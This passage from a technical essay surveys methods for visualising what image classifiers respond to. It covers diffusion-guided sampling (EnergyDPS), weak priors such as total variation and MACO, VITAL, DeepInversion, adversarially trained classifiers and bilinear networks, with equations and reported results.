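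### From maximising to sampling

An obvious weakness of the 2016 method was that its images of a class were nearly all alike. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it produced close-ups of one or a few flowers against a green background, even from different random starts. These images closely matched the photographs that activated the class most strongly, but real photographs of cardoons vary much more.

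Later that year, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, proposed drawing samples from p(x|c) instead of looking for its maximum. Their update has three parts:

x ← x + ε₁∇log p(x) + ε₂∇log p(c|x) + random noise

The first gradient moves the image towards a generic realistic one, the second moves it towards one that the classifier assigns to class c, and the noise keeps the search moving between different images of the class. To estimate the gradient of log p(x) without knowing p(x), they trained a network to remove noise from images. The change it makes to a slightly noisy image points towards more probable images and, under ideal conditions, is proportional to this gradient. The method modelled the data poorly when applied directly to pixels, and the search moved slowly, so they applied it to the generator's codes instead. After they made further changes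 to the generator's training, the images of each class became more varied and more realistic.

The results were best when ε₁ and ε₂ differed. In one version, ε₂ was 100,000 times as large as ε₁. Bayes' rule gives both gradients the same weight, so this sampler targeted a modified p(x|c) that gives the classifier more weight.

### Why the most probable image is untypical

A more basic problem with looking for a maximum is that the point of highest density can be far from almost all samples. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions whose coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell of radius about √d, because the squared distance from the origin is a sum of d squared coordinates that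 average 1 each. Zhou and colleagues show that the probability of a sample falling within √d/2 of the origin is at most exp(−9d/64).

For the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, the shell has a radius of about 28, and the probability that a sample lands within 14 of the origin is below 10⁻⁴⁷. The density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie in the shell because its volume is so much larger. The maximum is an image of zeros, so it does not show that a typical sample is noise.

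In the same calculation, moving from a typical sample to the centre raises log p(x) by about d/2, or 392, while raising the probability of the class from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.7 to log p(c|x). If a real density model behaved similarly, a search that maximised log p(x) + log p(c|x) would favour bland images over ones that the classifier recognises clearly.

Real density models show something like this. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) looked for the most probable images under diffusion models, which generate an image from pure noise by removing the noise in many small steps. They got blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which they began to push towards high density. The training data contained no cartoons, and ordinary sampling never returned such images in practice. Blurring an image raised its likelihood.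 On a dataset of faces, the correlation between a model's likelihood estimates and the amount of information in the image was 97 per cent.

Defining a prototype as the most likely input of the class is less attractive than it sounds. The most likely image is also a typical one when images have two pixels, but with 784 pixels or more it may be an image that nobody would ever encounter. The MNIST prototypes computed in 2017 with an expert, meaning a density model of the data, still looked realistic. The problem may therefore be mild for simple images and weak density models, or the search may stop before it reaches the true maximum.

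### A distribution in place of a prototype

Zhou and colleagues conclude that an interpretation should be a distribution of images. They start with the distribution of natural images, p(x), and a score s(x) that measures how strongly an image activates the part of the network under study. Among all distributions q whose images have an average score of at least m, they choose the one closest to p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. If the constraint has a multiplier β, then setting the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero gives

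log(q(x)/p(x)) = βs(x) + constant

and therefore

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each image keeps its natural frequency, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. For every extra unit of score, the factor grows by exp(β). At β = 0 the result is simply the distribution of natural images, and a larger β gives more weight to images with high scores.

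The Bayes derivation is a special case of this formula. If the score is log p(c|x) and β is 1, the numerator is p(x)p(c|x), Z is p(c), and q(x) is p(x|c). For other values of β, the numerator is p(x)p(c|x)^β, which is equivalent to the unequal weighting used in 2016.

To draw samples, Zhou and colleagues guide a diffusion model, a method they call EnergyDPS:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean image hidden in the current noisy one.
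3. Compute the score of this estimate and the gradient that would raise it.
4. Remove a little noise as usual, and also move the image a small step along the gradient.
5. Repeat until no noise is left.

The method needs no extra training, but it only approximates the target distribution. Exact sampling would require knowing how the score changes the distribution at every noise level, and the method uses the gradient in step 3 instead. In the experiments, guidance was also switched off whenever the score exceeded a set cap. The samples are also not especially close to ordinary images. For one feature, a standard measure of distance from unguided samples rose from 30 to 65 as the average activation rose from 6 to 16.

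In one of their examples, a search for the maximum of a feature would have shown only a tennis ball and missed the court. The highest-scoring images consistently contained a ball, in more varied surroundings, while lower-scoring ones contained the green surfaces and white lines of a tennis court, often without a ball.

### What the ratings show

Zhou and colleagues tested their method, EnergyDPS, on DINOv3, a large vision model that produces general-purpose descriptions of images instead of class labels. They randomly picked 100 features from a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks down a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO, which is activation maximisation with hand-designed constraints, and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion generate suitable images. They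 tuned all three methods to reach similar activations, so differences in the ratings should not simply reflect how strongly the images activated the features.

Four people and two AI models saw four images at a time without being told which method had produced them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clearly it was visible, from 1 (not really visible) to 4 (very clear).

| Method | Mean of human raters | Range across the four people | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
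|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.31–3.57 | 2.90 | 3.09 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 1.31–2.24 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| MACO | 1.92 | 1.02–2.77 | 2.09 | 2.57 |

On this scale, a 2 means a weak or vague hint of a shared concept and a 3 means a reasonably visible one, so a gain of one point is substantial. All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average, but its lead over MACO varied widely. One person rated them 2.90 and 2.77, and another 3.57 and 1.02. The human means differ slightly from the plain averages of the four people's scores (2.88, 1.79 and 2.02), but EnergyDPS is well ahead on either calculation.

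The study is a pilot on internal features of a large model, whereas a digit classifier's prototypes represent the class outputs of a small one. It measured whether raters could see a common theme, and the features have no correct labels against which to check descriptions of them. Zhou and colleagues call a distribution faithful if its images activate the feature strongly, which is a weaker requirement than correctly showing how the network uses what it responds to.

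*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence for class outputs, and describes ordinary activation-maximisation images as abstract and hard to interpret. Its method fills the blanks in a sentence with words, gives the sentence to Stable Diffusion, and adjusts the words until the resulting images get a high probability for the chosen class. The prompt is readable too, and a language model writes a report on what the images have in common. In a study with 100 online participants, people compared images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer, which also uses a diffusion model, with heatmaps of features that an ImageNet classifier uses. They more often saw a similarity in meaning or context for DEXTER, and in shape, texture or colour for DiffExplainer. Because both methods use a decoder, the study provides little evidence about whether people would have done worse without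 one.

Zhou and colleagues object that words cannot express everything a network responds to. On one DINOv3 feature, DEXTER's images reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. Zhou and colleagues accept that the loss is smaller for class outputs, because class labels are usually words already. A digit classifier is an awkward case because a prompt can easily include "seven" but can't easily describe the exact slant or gap in a stroke that makes the classifier choose 7 over 1.

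### What a natural-image prior can miss

Zhou and colleagues, who defend this view, distinguish interpretability from realism. They use natural images as the reference because people can inspect them and because the model was trained on them. Where people cannot read the raw data, as with seismic waveforms, they suggest putting the prior on something readable that researchers reconstruct from the data, such as a map of how fast waves travel underground.

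The choice of prior affects the result. When they replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on faces, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, although a second measure barely changed. They also concede that a prior over natural images can favour plausible-looking pictures and miss unnatural evidence that the classifier uses. In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues admit that a powerful prior can make misleading pictures more likely.

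Any good model of handwritten digits would assign a very low density to the evolved patterns of strokes and bars that fooled LeNet, so a search with that model as its prior would be unlikely to return them. Montavon and colleagues therefore recommend a deliberately weak prior, which they call an "expert", for checking a classifier for faults, and a stronger one for learning about a class that the classifier already predicts correctly.

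## The case for reading prototypes without a decoder

Someone checking a digit classifier for faults wants to know what it responds to, including things nobody would expect, so an odd prototype is useful evidence. If the classifier gives a few disconnected strokes a probability of 0.99 for "3", a decoder that turns them into a well-formed 3 hides that response. The search for a prototype does add some patterns of its own, and a prior should remove only those.

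Olah and colleagues similarly argue in *Feature Visualization* that a synthesised image helps to separate the features that activate a unit from those that merely tend to appear with them, as in the lawn mower example. A strong prior brings some of those accompanying features back. Weak priors largely avoid this, but they produce images less like the inputs a classifier receives in practice.

The main counterargument is that training barely constrains how a classifier behaves on inputs far from its data. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) therefore favours keeping the search near natural images. This lack of constraint is a good reason to doubt that an odd prototype shows how the classifier handles ordinary digits, but a weaker reason to ignore the prototype when looking for faults, since the classifier will still output "3" if it receives an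 image with those strokes.

### Dumbbells with arms

The best-known example in favour of reading prototypes without a decoder comes from *Inceptionism*, in which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and adjusted the image towards a class such as "banana". This worked poorly until they required the image to have some of the statistics of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. When they did the same for "dumbbell", the pictures contained dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

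The weak prior, a preference for similar neighbouring pixels, contains no information about arms, so the arms must have come from the classifier. A decoder could have added them itself, like the grass around the lawn mower. Still, the evidence is anecdotal and limited to four pictures from one network. Mordvintsev and colleagues report no follow-up on real photographs, such as editing out the arm to see whether the probability of "dumbbell" falls.

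Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found a similar case in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016). They maximised the ImageNet class "reel" (a fishing reel) from a starting image that contained a fish, and the search added more fish but no reels. This is weaker evidence than the arms because the starting image already had a fish in it.

Another experiment suggests that prototypes made of scattered parts can be accurate. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, extracted the six main features behind each ImageNet class, found a small crop of a real photograph to match each feature, and stacked the six crops into one image. They took crops only from photographs that the network had assigned to other classes. The crops for "basketball", for example, came from photographs classified as a balloon, a racket, a wooden spoon, a rugby ball and a volleyball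 (twice). The network, a ResNet50, still assigned the stacked image to the intended class for 710 of the 1,000 classes.

Every pixel in these images came from a photograph, so the result cannot be due to noise from a pixel search. It supports the second reading of the scattered bell peppers, that loose parts are enough for the classifier. It does not show that the network ignores overall shape when shape is available. The figure also varied. It was 43 per cent for a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial changes, and 30 per cent for the ordinary ResNet50 when Herdt and Otero Baguer took the features from an earlier layer.

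### Smoothing and shaking the image

Montavon and colleagues describe prototypes of photographic classes as mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places, when the basic objective's squared penalty is the only one used. This penalty treats each pixel separately, so it does little to suppress faint noise spread over the whole image.

Total variation targets that noise by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

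TV(x) = Σ |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| + |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)|

A row of eight pixels that alternate between 0 and 1 has a penalty of 7. The penalty is only 1 if the first four pixels are 0 and the rest are 1, and it is also 1 if the row ramps gradually from 0 to 1. The penalty therefore suppresses fine noise without favouring blurred edges over sharp ones. *Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks* (2019), which used it on a network that outlines tumours in brain scans, describes it as preserving edges. But the penalty is still higher for an edge than for a flat area, and Olah and colleagues warn that it discourages genuine detail along with noise. This could matter for digits. A white pen stroke adds 2 to the penalty for every row it crosses, whether it is one pixel wide or four, so a strong penalty favours a few thick strokes over many thin ones.

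Blurring has a similar effect without a penalty formula. The experimenter blurs the image slightly after each step. In one version of their gradient search on ImageNet classes, Nguyen and colleagues combined a slight blur with shrinking every pixel value by 0.1 per cent per step and setting the weakest fifth of the pixels to zero, and the images became more recognisable. Blurring the image weakens edges as well as noise, so some researchers blur the gradient instead, which lets fine detail build up if the gradient keeps adding it.

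Random shifts work differently. Before each step, the experimenter moves the image by a few pixels, often with a slight rotation or change of size, and computes the gradient for this altered version. The search then maximises the average score over many alterations τ:

maximise over x: E[S_c(τ(x))]

Olah and colleagues trace part of the noise to layers that move across the image several pixels at a time. Some pixels then affect more of the layer's outputs than others, which puts a checkerboard pattern into the gradient. The checkerboard is fixed to the pixel grid, so if the image is shifted randomly between steps, the checkerboard contributions tend to cancel, while a texture that the network detects anywhere keeps accumulating. Of all the weak priors, random shifts come closest to removing only what the search introduced. However, some high-frequency patterns remained when *Analysing Deep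 Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) combined random shifts with blurring and rescaling.

These priors are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation, the squared penalty and random transformations, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) adopts the method of Olah and colleagues. Both use them for directions inside a network instead of class outputs.

An essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems, also titled *Feature Visualization*, criticizes how researchers choose such priors. They keep a change to the procedure if it makes the pictures more intelligible and drop it if it doesn't. Readable pictures from a procedure tuned this way are poor evidence that the network has learned readable features. The essay adds that nobody has conclusively shown that classifiers ignore high-frequency patterns in real images. This makes it hard to remove only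 the patterns the search introduced, because researchers would need to know which ones those are.

Zhou and colleagues object that every penalty, like the squared one, acts as a prior over images, so the picture reflects the penalty as well as the classifier. This is true, but total variation adds only a bias toward smoothness, which can be written in one line of algebra. A viewer can allow for excessive smoothness much more easily than for everything a decoder has learned about photographs.

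### Searching over waves instead of pixels

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Long waves form the broad areas of light and dark, and short waves form the fine detail. In photographs, the long waves are much stronger.

Olah and colleagues ran the search over the waves, writing the image as

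x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where z holds the numbers that the search adjusts, w is a fixed weight for each wave, larger for slow ones, and F⁻¹ adds the waves back together. The weight enters twice. The gradient with respect to z contains a factor of w, and a change in z changes the image by another factor of w. With plain gradient ascent, each wave therefore moves at a speed proportional to w², and a wave with a tenth of the weight moves a hundred times more slowly.

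The method changes only the path the search takes. The search can still reach every image, and the best possible image stays the same. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different local optima, but it seemed to reduce noise even without any other priors.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that this was not enough for newer networks. They computed prototypes for all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer and found much more energy in the fast waves than photographs have. Their method, MACO, fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of photographs, r, and lets the search change only the phases φ:

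x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})

MACO prevents high-frequency waves from being stronger than they are in an average photograph. It lets the search change the phase because people recognise objects mainly by phase. It also adds random noise and random crops during the search.

To test it, they computed prototypes for 500 classes on each of three networks. Six other classifiers assigned the ResNet's MACO prototypes to the intended class 82 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 64 per cent for the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues. They also showed 174 online participants two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy would activate a class output more. People who had seen MACO prototypes chose correctly more often than people who had seen Fourier prototypes. The Fourier group's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a group who had seen no prototypes,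 which is serious evidence against the older weak priors, at least for large networks.

The constraints have drawbacks. On one transformer, prototypes made with the full method reached an average logit of 5.1, compared with 11.7 for those made without the crops and noise, although the latter were less like photographs of the class on both of the paper's measures. Fel and colleagues concede that revealing what a network has learned, including spurious features, may require images that depart from the natural spectrum. MACO rules out such images, so it may hide some of the oddities that avoiding a decoder is meant to reveal.

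### Matching activations with VITAL

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, stop maximising the class output. They look for an image whose activations inside the network have the same distribution as those of real images. Older methods tend to repeat a pattern all over the picture, which gives a channel (the map of where one learned feature occurs) far more high values than a photograph would. Matching the distribution discourages this. For a class prototype, the procedure is:

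1. Pick 50 random photographs of the class and record their activations at five layers.
2. In each channel, sort each photograph's activations from lowest to highest and average the sorted lists over the 50 photographs.
3. Pass the current image through the network. In each channel, its lowest activation gets the lowest value in the averaged list as its target, the next lowest gets the next value, and so on.
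4. Change the pixels to reduce the mean squared difference between activations and targets.
5. Repeat with random shifts, adding mild penalties on total variation and pixel size where needed.

For example, if a channel has three positions with current activations (5, 1, 3) and the averaged list is (0, 2, 4), the targets are (4, 0, 2) and the loss is 1. The highest value stays in the same position, so the loss controls how much of a feature the picture contains but not where it appears. Görgün and colleagues report trouble with complex spatial arrangements, such as that of an ambulance, and attribute the missing local detail in some animals to the matching.

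VITAL can also weight each activation by its relevance, using a method that traces a unit's activation backwards through the network and divides it among earlier units. This matters most for units inside the network. A unit that detects birds' beaks may often be active in photographs with grass, and the weights keep the grass out of its picture. For class prototypes, Görgün and colleagues leave the weights out by default. When they included the weights for "agaric", a mushroom, the picture concentrated on the cap and the colour of the spores. They describe the choice as a trade-off between making the picture easier for people to interpret and staying faithful to the network's reasoning, so their default favours ease of interpretation.

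They compared VITAL with MACO, the Fourier method and DeepInversion. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepInversion as a way to train one network from another without the original data. DeepInversion maximises the class output and matches the mean and variance of each channel to values stored in the network. The table gives the results for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. FID measures how far a set of images is from real photographs in a network's internal features, and lower is better. The CLIP test measures whether CLIP, a separate model of images and captions, matches the images to the right class name out of 1,000.

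| Images | ResNet50 assigns the intended class | FID | CLIP chooses the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21% | 422 | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 361 | 13% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 30% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 67% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69% |

On four other networks, CLIP chose the right name for 56 to 68 per cent of VITAL's prototypes and 4 to 18 per cent of MACO's.

VITAL's 99.9 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the procedure almost guarantees a confident classification. In a ResNet50, the logit of a class is a weighted sum of each channel's average activation in the final block, plus a constant. If the prototype matches the sorted lists there, its channel averages equal those of the 50 photographs, so its logit equals their average logit. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is also aligned with their objective. The CLIP results are better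 evidence because CLIP was not used to make the pictures.

MACO's 29 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the 82 per cent or more that Fel and colleagues got from networks other than those that produced the prototypes. The two papers used different ResNets and image sizes. Size seems to matter a great deal, since MACO's figure fell to 2 per cent when Görgün and colleagues enlarged its images to 1,024 pixels a side.

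The first user study of VITAL had 58 participants and three tasks. In the first two, people rated from 1 to 5 how well a class prototype fitted a given word, and how well a picture for an inner unit fitted real image patches that activate it. In both tasks, VITAL received roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the third task, people described a prototype in their own words without knowing the class, and a language model scored how close each description was to the class name. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 above those of MACO and DeepInversion. At the fifth percentile, VITAL scored about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

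The second study, with 42 participants, followed the covered-photograph procedure that Fel and colleagues had used. For class outputs, people chose correctly 100 per cent of the time with VITAL and with DeepInversion, 93 per cent with MACO and 90 per cent with the Fourier method. For inner units, they did so 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the Fourier method. The exact percentages for class outputs are consistent with 42 answers per method, which would make VITAL's lead over MACO three answers. The study covered only four classes and reports no comparison group that worked without the pictures, so it doesn't show how many people would have chosen correctly without them.

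### Outside information without a decoder

Görgün and colleagues object to decoders for the same reasons as Olah and colleagues, but VITAL's own realism comes from training photographs. For a ResNet50 with standard layer sizes, the averaged lists for one class contain more than 1.5 million numbers, at least ten times as many as the picture. Many of these numbers are redundant, but all of them come from photographs of the class. The objective does not include the class output.

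Their own tests show how much the results depend on the reference photographs. They contaminated the reference set with images from other classes but left the classifier unchanged. With 20 such images, CLIP's success fell from 67 to 47 per cent, while the ResNet50 still assigned 99.9 per cent of the prototypes to the intended class. When they chose reference images without regard to class, the pictures were no longer coherent.

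This makes VITAL less reliable for finding faults. If most photographs of dumbbells include arms, the channels that respond to arms will be active in the reference set, and VITAL will tend to produce images with arms whether or not the class output depends on them. A decoder creates the same ambiguity. Relevance weights could reduce it, but the default class prototypes don't use them. VITAL is also unlikely to find a pattern that raises the class output but never occurs in photographs. It shows which properties of the reference photographs the network preserves, which is useful, but it doesn't show what the network would classify as a dumbbell.

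Methods that work without a decoder use very different amounts of outside information. Total variation assumes only that images are smooth. MACO uses the same average spectrum for every class, and VITAL uses photographs of the class being visualized.

DeepInversion is harder to place because the means and variances it matches summarise the training data but are also part of the classifier. They come from batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations and keep running averages of them during training, and the classifier uses them for every image it classifies. DeepInversion needs no photographs, and a prototype that matches these statistics arguably contains nothing from outside the network.

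To measure how much the stored statistics contribute, Yin and colleagues generated images from a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, trained a new network on only those images, and tested it on real photographs. The new network reached 14 per cent accuracy when they generated the images without a prior, 30 per cent with total variation and the squared penalty, and 91 per cent when they added the stored statistics, compared with 95 per cent for the original network. The classifier therefore contained most of the useful information that the weak priors failed to recover. However, the method does not work on vision transformers, which lack the layers that store these statistics. It also works less well for single images, because the statistics describe a whole batch computed together. On the ImageNet ResNet50, CLIP recognised 30 per cent of the prototypes computed in batches of 64 but only 5 per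 cent of those computed one at a time.

### Evidence from small classifiers

Most of these results come from large ImageNet networks. CIFAR-10 comes closest to a small case, with ten classes, but the networks trained on it were still deep. The DeepInversion experiment used CIFAR-10, and so did Görgün and colleagues when they ran VITAL on a ResNet50. The network assigned every VITAL prototype to the intended class, but only 6 per cent of the Fourier prototypes, fewer than guessing would give. CLIP recognised 78 per cent of VITAL's prototypes, 11 per cent of the Fourier ones and 85 per cent of real photographs.

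For handwritten digits, there is little evidence about priors beyond the squared penalty in the 2017 comparison. Blandfort and colleagues use an MNIST classifier to illustrate prototypes but don't compare priors on it. Fel and colleagues did not observe the excess of high frequencies in LeNet, so MACO may solve a problem that small digit classifiers don't have.

Some of these methods would also behave differently on digits. MNIST digits are centred in the frame, and a classifier may rely on that, in which case a search with large random shifts would remove information the classifier uses. VITAL would change more, because in a fully connected network, such as a simple digit classifier without convolutions, each unit produces one number per image and there are no positions to sort. The target for each unit would be its average activation over the reference digits, so the method would resemble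 the penalty that Montavon and colleagues used to keep a prototype close to the average image of its class.

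## The case for changing the classifier instead

Weak priors and decoders are used to get a more readable prototype without changing the classifier. Some researchers think the classifier itself should change. If the classifier confidently assigns static to a class, an unreadable prototype describes it correctly, and a readable one requires a classifier that works differently. Researchers have tried changing the training objective, the function that the layers compute, or only the last layer. The objection to all these changes is that a prototype of the new classifier may reveal little about the old one.

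### Training against small changes

Adversarial training minimises the usual loss, L(x, y) = −log p(y|x), after the worst small change to each training image:

minimise over θ: E[ max L_θ(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here θ is the classifier's weights, δ is the change to the image, and ε is the maximum length of that change. Each step of training searches for the change that most increases the loss, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. Experimenters choose ε small enough that a person would still give the image the same label. Engstrom and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as a prior on the features a network can learn, which takes effect during training rather than when someone computes a picture.

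For a linear classifier with two classes and score w·x + b, the worst change of length ε to the input x moves the score by ε‖w‖ towards the wrong class. Large weights therefore lower accuracy after the worst change unless they separate the classes well. The table shows this for the two-pixel example, where the ordinary classifier gives pixel two a negative weight to cancel the effect of lighting. Each row describes the linear classifier that is most accurate after the worst change of length ε.

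| ε in training | Weight on pixel two, per unit on pixel one | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy after the worst change of length 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.73 | 75% | 54% |
| 0.22 | 0 | 69% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 68% | 61% |

Weights of opposite sign make the classifier fragile, because an adversary can move the pixels in opposite directions. Training with an ε of 0.22 reduces the weight of pixel two to zero, and a larger ε makes it positive. As ε approaches 0.56, half the distance between the class means, the weights approach a multiple of the difference between the means, (1, 0.5). The prototype is still a multiple of the weights, so it now resembles the class, but accuracy falls to about 67 per cent.

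A deep network has no single weight vector, but its input gradient plays a similar role near each image. Ordinary training barely constrains this gradient. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a result that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Adversarial training does constrain the gradients, because it follows them to search for adversarial examples.

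Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain why the constrained gradients tend to look like something recognizable. Suppose realistic images form a thin, curved surface (a manifold) in the space of all images. The gradient at an image then has one part along the surface and another pointing away from it. A penalty on the gradient's length shrinks both parts. The classifier needs the part along the surface to tell the training images apart, but it can lose the other part without fitting them any worse. The remaining gradient therefore consists mostly of changes that lead to other realistic images. Srinivas and colleagues support this argument with experiments but don't prove it rigorously. It can fail, as in the two-pixel example, where real images vary a little in the direction that training suppresses. That variation contains information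 about the class, so accuracy falls.

### Class images from robust classifiers

Engstrom and colleagues made recognisable pictures from the features of robust networks. For a given feature, different starting images led to the same concept, which also appeared in the test photographs that activated the feature most. They argue that these pictures come entirely from the model, since the search had no added prior.

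In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used gradient descent to find images with a low loss for a chosen class in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, without a decoder or a smoothness penalty. On ImageNet, the results were varied and recognisable. Their Inception Score, which is higher when another network classifies the images confidently and the images cover many classes, was 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. But their FID was 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suspect that the Inception Score overstates the quality of their images because they are essentially adversarial examples, which other networks often classify confidently too.

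The search also used some outside information. Each run started from a random image drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the class's photographs, and had to stay within a set distance of that image. The starting image was a coloured blur that already had the typical layout of the class, much like the class average in the 2017 digit comparison.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, removed this help. They started from uniform noise, followed the gradient of log p(c|x), and stopped when the probability passed 0.9. They then measured how many dimensions the resulting images of a class filled, using the participation ratio

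d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the variances of the images along their principal directions. If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, d equals k. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Because the search stops at the threshold, an image keeps as much of its starting noise as the classifier tolerates, and this classifier tolerated nearly all of it.

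Across 18 networks, greater robustness was associated with fewer dimensions. Even the most robust networks accepted a far larger set of images than people would, and their images began to match human perception only for the classes with the fewest dimensions. The confidence threshold of 0.9 was high for these networks, which typically assign 0.6 to 0.7 to photographs they classify correctly. Still, the result suggests that adversarial training makes readable prototypes easier to find without making the classifier reject unreadable ones.

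### When gradients become readable and what it costs

More robustness does not always give more readable gradients. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust-training methods at many strengths. They compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, which estimate how to make an image more typical of the data. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. Past a certain point, the networks also became insensitive to changes that keep an image realistic, and their accuracy fell steeply.

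Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy, even with standard settings. Engstrom and colleagues found that it cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76 to 58 per cent, while raising its accuracy under attack from 0.1 to 35 per cent. With only nine broad animal classes, ordinary accuracy fell from 98 to 92 per cent. Santurkar and colleagues made their ImageNet pictures with a network that was only 45 per cent accurate. *MAGIC* (2022) keeps accuracy high by training against very small changes, which still gives structured gradients.

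A readable gradient can also contain little information about the class. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) proves that when training images are sparse, and under constraints that rule out a constant classifier, the most locally robust classifier has gradients proportional to the training image. At a training image of a 7, the gradient of every class score, including the score for "3", is then a positive or negative copy of that 7. The gradient for "3" is recognisable but contains no information about the shape of a 3. On a subset of MNIST, the alignment between gradients and training images weakened as Walker and colleagues added more altered copies of the training images.

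Using a model of the data during training can also make prototypes readable. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) adds a term to the training loss that pushes gradients to align with realistic changes, and uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder to estimate which changes are realistic. However, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes evidence that better-aligned gradients make it easier to reconstruct private training data from a model.

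A robust network's prototype is weak evidence of how the original classifier works. The ImageNet accuracies above imply that the two networks give different answers on at least 18 per cent of test images. They also seem to use images differently, since the robust ResNet50 in Herdt and Otero Baguer's test with stacked crops recognised far fewer classes from loose parts than the ordinary one. In the two-pixel example, the robust classifier no longer uses pixel two to cancel lighting, so its prototype lacks the negative sign on that pixel and cannot show that the original classifier does use it that way.

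Defenders can reply that people should use the robust classifier, so that the prototype explains the classifier making the decisions. Pictures made with a robust classifier can still expose its faults. When Santurkar and colleagues trained one kind of robust classifier to tell horses from zebras, their attempts to turn pictures of zebras into horses failed, apparently because the classifier associated horses with blue sky. Another option is to keep the original classifier and use a robust network only to measure distances between images, as *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) does. The explanation then concerns the original classifier, but the robust network acts as a prior and can influence the picture as a decoder would.

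### Bilinear networks

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, change the function that a layer computes. Instead of passing one weighted sum through a nonlinear function such as a ReLU, hidden unit a of a bilinear layer takes two weighted sums and multiplies them:

h_a = (w_a·x)(v_a·x) = xᵀ(w_a v_aᵀ)x

If the score of a class is a weighted sum of the hidden units, with weights p_a, then

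S(x) = Σ_a p_a h_a = xᵀBx, with B = Σ_a p_a w_a v_aᵀ

The entry of B in row i and column j is the contribution of pixel i multiplied by pixel j. The order of the two pixels makes no difference to their product, so one can replace B by the average of B and its transpose without changing any score. This symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_i and perpendicular eigenvectors u_i of length 1, which gives

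S(x) = Σ_i λ_i (u_i·x)²

Each eigenvector contains one number per pixel, so anyone can display it as an image. Inputs that match an eigenvector raise the score if its eigenvalue is positive and lower it if the eigenvalue is negative. Computing the eigenvectors takes only linear algebra on the weights, with no search, starting image or decoder.

For example, suppose a score is just pixel one times pixel two. Then

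x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The eigenvector with equal pixels raises the score, and the one with opposite pixels lowers it. Because of the squares, an image and its negative always get the same score.

The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is an exact solution to activation maximisation at a fixed image length, because no other image of the same length has a higher logit. Erhan and colleagues used the same constraint in 2009. The eigenvector may contain negative pixel values, so it may not be a valid input to the classifier. The MNIST network also has a linear layer before the bilinear one. Pearce and colleagues computed the eigenvectors after that layer and used its weights to translate them into pixels. The formula for the score remains exact, but the translated images need not be perpendicular to each other or have the highest logit for their length.

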